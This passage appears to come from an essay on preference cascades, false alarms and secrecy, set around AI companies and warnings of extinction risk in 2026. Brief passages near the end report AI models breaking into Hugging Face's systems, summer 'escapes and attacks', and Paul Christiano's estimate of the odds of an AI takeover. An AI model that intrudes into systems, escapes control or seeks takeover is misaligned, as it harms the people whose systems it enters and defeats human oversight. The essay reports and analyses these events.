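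The institute's argument is weaker when it cites scholars who hold that AI can only reflect or remix what people have already written, because AI models have since helped find weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed for years. But its complaint about attention doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Officials who spend time on AGI have less time for the harms of today's systems, and most of the researchers in the London survey named more ordinary worries than extinction.

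A company's claim that AGI is near is weak evidence, because the company has a reason to say so whether or not it is true. The same claim is much better evidence when it comes from someone who loses money or a job by making it.

### False alarms

A warning that comes to nothing may make people ignore the next one. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon find out whether they were right. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher. The researchers controlled for many other differences between areas, and although some may remain, the result is what we would expect if people had stopped listening.

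Studies of hurricanes are more reassuring. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolina coast within two months of each other. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that a false alarm over Bertha had little effect on whether people evacuated for Fran. Such evacuations are rare, and people can follow the storm on television and see why the forecast changed.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low rates, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions.

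These results may not apply to warnings about AGI, which may take decades to prove right or wrong, whereas a tornado warning does so within an hour. But earlier hype seems to have had a similar effect on many of the superforecasters who underestimated AI. Although that hype consisted mostly of failed promises, failed warnings could have the same effect.

We can add this harm to the high-stakes rule. Let R be the later loss that a public false alarm would cause by making people less willing to listen. Sounding the alarm is then worthwhile only if

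p × L > C + (1 − p) × R

At 5 per cent, nineteen alarms in twenty will be false, so the expected harm from false alarms is 95 per cent of R. Suppose again that C is $10 million, and that R is $1 billion. The smallest loss that justifies a public alarm is then $19.2 billion, compared with $200 million for a private search.

This is an argument for investigating early and speaking later, as Google did with cold fusion. Had the company announced in 2015 that cold fusion might solve the energy crisis, its failure to find the effect would have been embarrassing. But silence makes sense only if somebody is investigating, and it has to end early enough for people to prepare. If preparing for a danger takes a long time, there may be no time to investigate quietly first.

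An expert can also reduce R by giving a probability. If she says there is a one in twenty chance of disaster and nothing happens, she hasn't been wrong, though some people will remember only that she warned them.

### Knowledge that is dangerous to share

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about discoveries they had decided not to publish in full. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of the week before. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

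The companies had already told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to post-quantum codes. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Criminals could have used a detailed publication to read private messages before anyone had time to replace the codes.

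The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research altogether, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing it. Their statement cites Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that being cautious about disclosing discoveries is different from slowing them. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding details while defenders work out what to do. But she thinks codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products,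 but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Whether she is right depends on how well the companies keep the secret. Suppose the world would replace the weak codes in six years without a warning, or in four if governments hurried, and a hostile state would find the weakness on its own in five. If nobody looks for it now, messages are exposed for one year. If the companies find it and keep the method secret, the new codes are ready a year before the hostile state succeeds. But if the method leaks after one year, messages are exposed for three. Research done now helps only if the researchers can protect the results, or if rivals are so close to the same discovery that a leak would change little.

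Even a careful announcement reveals something to attackers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him but that he couldn't yet disclose details. When asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. These are two of the most widely used kinds of cryptography. People needed to know what was affected to protect themselves, but his answer also showed attackers where to look.

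### Telling secrecy from embarrassment

Even when outsiders don't know what an expert is withholding, they can look at how she withholds it. An expert who fears ridicule hides her conclusion, and usually the fact that she has one. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their conclusion and said what they were leaving out and why. Szilard did much the same in 1939, when he tried to keep his measurements out of the journals while helping to warn the president.

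People who keep a secret for safety's sake also tell those who can act on it, whereas an embarrassed expert has no reason to tell anyone, except perhaps a friend. The companies told the government, and Prince's account suggests they told at least one large firm that would have to replace its codes.

The companies' own preparations are evidence too. They say they have moved up the replacement of their own codes from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. This work is expensive and would be pointless if they didn't believe their findings. Outsiders will be able to check much of it, because anyone who connects to a website can see which kind of code it offers.

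None of this proves the secret is real. People with nothing to show may also plead secrecy, and sceptics can't examine what they haven't seen. In cryptography, though, outsiders can test a claim without learning the method. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. Outsiders could therefore choose a test key and ask the companies to forge a signature with it. A weakness that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to confirm. A computer can check a mathematical proof of it, but experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

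The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their full results now and the results themselves once the old codes are out of use. Anyone could then confirm that the document existed in 2026 and hasn't changed since. A researcher who privately believes in a disreputable technology could do the same with a forecast, but her colleagues would see it too late to prepare.

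## How a subject becomes safe to discuss

A disreputable subject can become respectable within weeks, and the change often surprises even the people who wanted it. Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term "preference falsification", explained why in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). One person's opinion rarely decides what a country or a profession does, so someone choosing whether to voice an unpopular view mostly weighs how others will treat her against how much she dislikes pretending. As more people voice the view, each stands out less, and speaking becomes safer for others.

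Suppose the penalty for speaking is 100 points when nobody else has spoken, and falls by one point with each person who speaks. Someone whose dislike of pretending is worth 30 points will speak once 70 others have, so her threshold is 70. A colleague whose dislike is worth 80 points has a threshold of 20.

### A hundred thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard example in 1978, using a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions. In a group of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before he will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 speaks first, which prompts the person at 1. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the person at 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

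If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person at 0 still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because each is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in one crowd and a lone madman in the other, though the two crowds were almost identical. An observer of two scientific societies could make the same mistake and conclude that only one society's members were convinced, when the members of both privately agreed.

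These shifts are sudden because each person who speaks up prompts others to do the same. They are hard to predict because they depend on how many others each person is waiting for before speaking. An anonymous poll can measure opinions but not that number, which people may not know themselves. Kuran's main example was the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

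Kuran also noted that after such a change, people who sincerely held the old view have a reason to say they were only pretending. Recollections that historians gather afterwards will therefore exaggerate how many people secretly disagreed.

Repairing a broken chain is as easy as breaking it. The table starts with the crowd in which only one person speaks.

| What changes | How many of the 100 speak |
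|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One outsider whom everyone respects speaks too | 100 |
| An event lowers every threshold above zero by one | 100 |
| An organiser collects names privately and publishes them once 50 have signed | 100 |

The last repair works because nobody has to speak first. Fifty people have thresholds of 49 or less, so each can sign knowing that 49 other names will appear beside hers. Once the list is published, the person waiting for 50 others speaks, and the rest follow.

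### Crutzen's essay

In August 2006 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* about cooling the planet by releasing sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes have the same effect. The year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. In the 1970s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had suggested doing this deliberately, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had considered it in 1992, but few climate scientists had worked on it.

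Many of them feared that talk of a cheap remedy would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions, and this worried them more than ridicule did. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in a commentary supporting publication that some people had opposed it even after the essay passed peer review.

Crutzen was unusually well placed to go first. He had shared a Nobel Prize for work on how the ozone layer forms and breaks down, so nobody could easily call him ignorant of the stratosphere or indifferent to the environment. He also wrote that cutting emissions would be much better, but that the hope of cutting them enough looked like "a pious wish".

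Research grew quickly afterwards. The Royal Society published a major report in 2009, and climate-modelling groups in several countries began running the same simulations to compare results. No new technology explains the timing. Rising emissions gave other scientists the same reason to reconsider that Crutzen had, but that had been true for years. This is among the clearest cases we have of one eminent person making a subject easier to discuss.

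Experiments remained much harder than discussion. In 2021 the Swedish space agency called off a Harvard team's balloon flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the far north. The flight would have tested only equipment. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

### Cambridge as a counterweight

Huw Price and his co-founders tried to make a whole group of subjects safe to discuss, as Crutzen had done for one. Price writes that they wanted the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to act as a "reputational counterweight" for neglected risks. One of the founders, Martin Rees, had recently been president of the Royal Society. Early press coverage showed the difficulty they faced, with BBC News announcing the plan in November 2012 as a study of the risk of a robot uprising.

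The centre later made reputation a research subject. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported five subprojects, including one on how the culture of science affects warnings of extreme risk. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where several researchers, whom the organisers called mavericks, talked about their experiences in nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organisers asked whether science could build a "Maverick Room" to protect useful dissenters from its own tendency to reject them.

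The guest list suggests that Crutzen only partly succeeded, because geoengineering researchers still felt they had a reputation problem eleven years after his essay. It also shows the risk of lending one's reputation to a subject. In 2015 Price wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi's cold fusion reactor, and Rossi's claims were later discredited. Such support is useful only if the people who give it can also withdraw it.

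How much difference the centre made to AI is hard to say, because so much else happened soon after it opened.

### AI, from 2014 to 2023

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues warned in a newspaper article that AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk recommended it online, and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that Musk did more than Hawking to end the silence about the subject, because Hawking's careful tone signalled that it was dangerous to discuss. In his account, Musk spoke without that caution, and journalists who expected him to suffer for it saw that he didn't.

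The following January, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a private conference in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists. The institute's open letter called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands signed it, including Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer Katja Grace's survey. The letter mentioned avoiding "pitfalls" but not extinction, so researchers could support it without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone.

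In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google a few weeks earlier so that he could speak freely, signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that many people in the field had until then expressed such concerns only in private.

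Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, but Grace's surveys partly support him, since the typical anonymous estimate was already 5 per cent in 2016. He used the last method in the table. He gathered the names first and released them together, and kept the text so short that signers had little else to disagree about.

### September 2026

By the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies could say publicly that development was too fast. More than 1,300 of them had signed a July petition for tools to slow it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But few current employees had said plainly that their own work might kill everyone.

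On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of rapidly growing machine intelligence. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he also called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. Two days later, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

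A few hours after Clark's post, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He also said, according to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

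The posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Others at the companies then began to speak:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.
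- Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.
- Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down.
- Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But he and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they wrote, which made them more unusual than Coxon. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts eleven earlier public departures over such concerns, starting with the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had left both companies in one week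 of February 2026, but those departures started nothing comparable.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators, told the New York Times that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which reprints the New York Times report, also quotes messages from inside Anthropic. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another said that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

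These messages suggest that some Anthropic staff already knew what their colleagues thought, so correcting misperceptions of one another's views would have changed little for them. They had lacked an example of someone saying it publicly. Kuran's warning about hindsight applies here too, because an employee who had been unconcerned in August had good reason to join in with "we've all been saying".

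### Resignations, dismissals and what changed

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, called these events a "preference cascade", a common name for the process Kuran described. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he credited Coxon with the tipping point.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on twelve major launches, resigned in early October. Robinson, who wasn't especially worried about extinction, complained that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of this criticism correct. At about this time, the company dismissed three safety researchers. It gave little public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether they were dismissed for being too outspoken. If other employees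 believed this was the reason, they will have become more reluctant to speak out.

Company leaders moved quickly, at least in words. Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon agreed. Before then, the companies had feared that an agreement to slow down would break competition law. At the end of the month their leaders signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House, which let them meet and agree on safety standards, according to *AI #188*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had written a second essay, setting out what a law should contain and what Anthropic had already done on its own.

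Nobody was required to stop, however. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August and released another new model in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown, and President Trump rejected the warnings altogether. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations and regulation, but they are still some way from passing a law.

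In November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety released another statement, which called the company "not a safe AI company". Its organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among the signers, according to The Next Web, and the centre counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Amodei had signed the centre's one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. Three and a half years later, concern about the danger was respectable enough for critics to use it against his company.

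### Was the cascade arranged?

Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm had helped arrange Coxon's interviews. The firm has advised Yudkowsky's institute and had tried to book Coxon for an interview on the day after he resigned. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked him whether he had worked with third parties.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), arguing that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined either company, and that he chose his moment with help from an organised network. Goertzel nonetheless thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

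Publicity can explain why so many people saw the posts, but not why Hubinger and Marks endorsed them under their own names, at some risk to themselves, or why Pachocki and Clark had spoken first. If Goertzel is right, though, Coxon is a poor example of someone changing his mind because of what he saw at work.

Kuran had considered that campaigners might start cascades deliberately. In 1999 he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people come to believe in a danger because they keep hearing about it, and others go along to avoid seeming callous. They thought this had led Americans to spend heavily on some minor risks. A cascade can therefore replace one kind of preference falsification with another. For example, an Anthropic engineer who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated may now keep quiet.

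### How bluntly to speak

Nate Soares had been telling people for years to speak as Coxon did. In the MIRI essay he argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the idea as shameful, and if she treats it as a serious and obvious threat, they are more likely to do the same. In Granovetter's terms, someone who raises the idea with embarrassment hardly counts as a speaker. Soares means content more than manner, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

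Soares's main example of timidity is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He describes it as more or less a requirement for AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. Afterwards, he noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies. He thinks they had never understood that the concern was extinction. The bill gave them little reason to, since people who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably propose more than annual reports.

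A friend who helped write the bill thought it was already slightly too controversial. When strong endorsements arrived for Soares's book in 2025, the friend admitted being surprised at what people in Washington would now accept, but pointed out that the fact that courage worked in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

Other readers of the essay made the more practical objection that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that it is hard to name anyone who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, built openly around extinction, rather than the same one with a few more restrictions. He remembers expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he concedes that hindsight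 may have made his memory more flattering.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This favours the friend's view if the aim was to pass a law, but Soares can say that such a law falls far short of preventing extinction.

Telling everyone to be blunt also has a problem. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent may think the present race reckless and still worry that a movement to stop it would make things worse. Stating that view exactly takes several sentences and sounds hesitant. Soares thinks people like her focus on the difference between 25 and 90 per cent and forget to mention that they would rather everyone stopped. His advice to say so is good for people who do want everyone to stop, but the others aren't cowards for leaving it out. One critic who rejects the thesis of Soares's book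 still agrees with him about shame, and suggests that people plainly state the claim they can defend with confidence.

### What moves the public

The best experimental evidence against leading with extinction comes from the Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants also acted, by signing a real petition for AI regulation.

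Campaigns show a similar pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, but the residents had a company to oppose and a decision they could hope to change, and most people have neither when the issue is extinction.

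Soares could accept all of this, because the trial measured what makes members of the public act after reading a short text, and he mostly wants experts and officials to stop disguising their views from one another. ControlAI told legislators about extinction directly and won the support of more than a hundred. Legislators can do something about the danger themselves, which may be why it moves them more than it moves the public. The trial took place six months before Coxon's posts, and warnings of extinction may score higher now that people have heard them from those who build AI.

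Warnings about AI compete with each other less than campaigners sometimes suggest. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The trial is a reason for speakers who sincerely worry about both to mention jobs or the environment to a general audience, though someone who worries only about extinction still could not honestly campaign about water bills.

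### Arguments, eminence and events

The main argument for worrying about AI has hardly changed since Bostrom's book, so it can't by itself explain why people spoke up in 2023 and again in 2026. Hinton's eminence explains more of what happened in 2023, because his warnings made it hard to dismiss the subject as the concern of cranks. But eminence explains much less of what happened in 2026, since Coxon was a junior researcher almost unknown outside the field.

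The economics writer Noah Smith asks in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* why news of Coxon's resignation spread when news of so many similar ones hadn't. He isn't sure, but all of his suggestions concern what AI had recently done. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for almost a century. In July the public had learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei included that attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself among his reasons for wanting to slow down.

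Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also pointed to events. He had published little in recent years, then gave three public lectures in November 2026. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He had already made his concern public in 2023, when he published an estimate of 22 per cent, though that estimate took people's likely precautions into account.

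Speaking bluntly about AI had already had some effect by early 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that Soares found no member of Congress willing to publicly endorse his and Yudkowsky's book in the summer of 2025, but that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress the following January. The same source's list of the year's events, however, shows how much AI's own behaviour strengthened their case afterwards, from its new skill at hacking in the spring to the escapes and attacks of the summer.

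Events weren't enough by themselves either. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and the flood of personal statements came about seven weeks later. In the table, an event that lowers everyone's threshold has the same effect as a respected speaker joining in, so the result alone doesn't show which was responsible. In September 2026, both probably were. The summer's incidents made many people more willing to speak, and Coxon gave them an occasion.

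To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to know what people privately believed before they spoke. Their private views should have changed shortly before their public ones if events persuaded them, but stayed the same for years if they only came to feel safer speaking. Grace's surveys suggest that feeling safer mattered more in 2023, because the typical anonymous estimate of the danger hadn't risen. No comparable survey covers the companies' staff in 2026. Clark wrote that he was having his doubts for the first time, while Coxon's colleagues said they had been talking this way all along.

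The difference matters for preparation. Society lost two months of warning if an employee became alarmed in July and spoke in September, but ten years if the employee had held the same view since 2016 and kept quiet until Coxon resigned.
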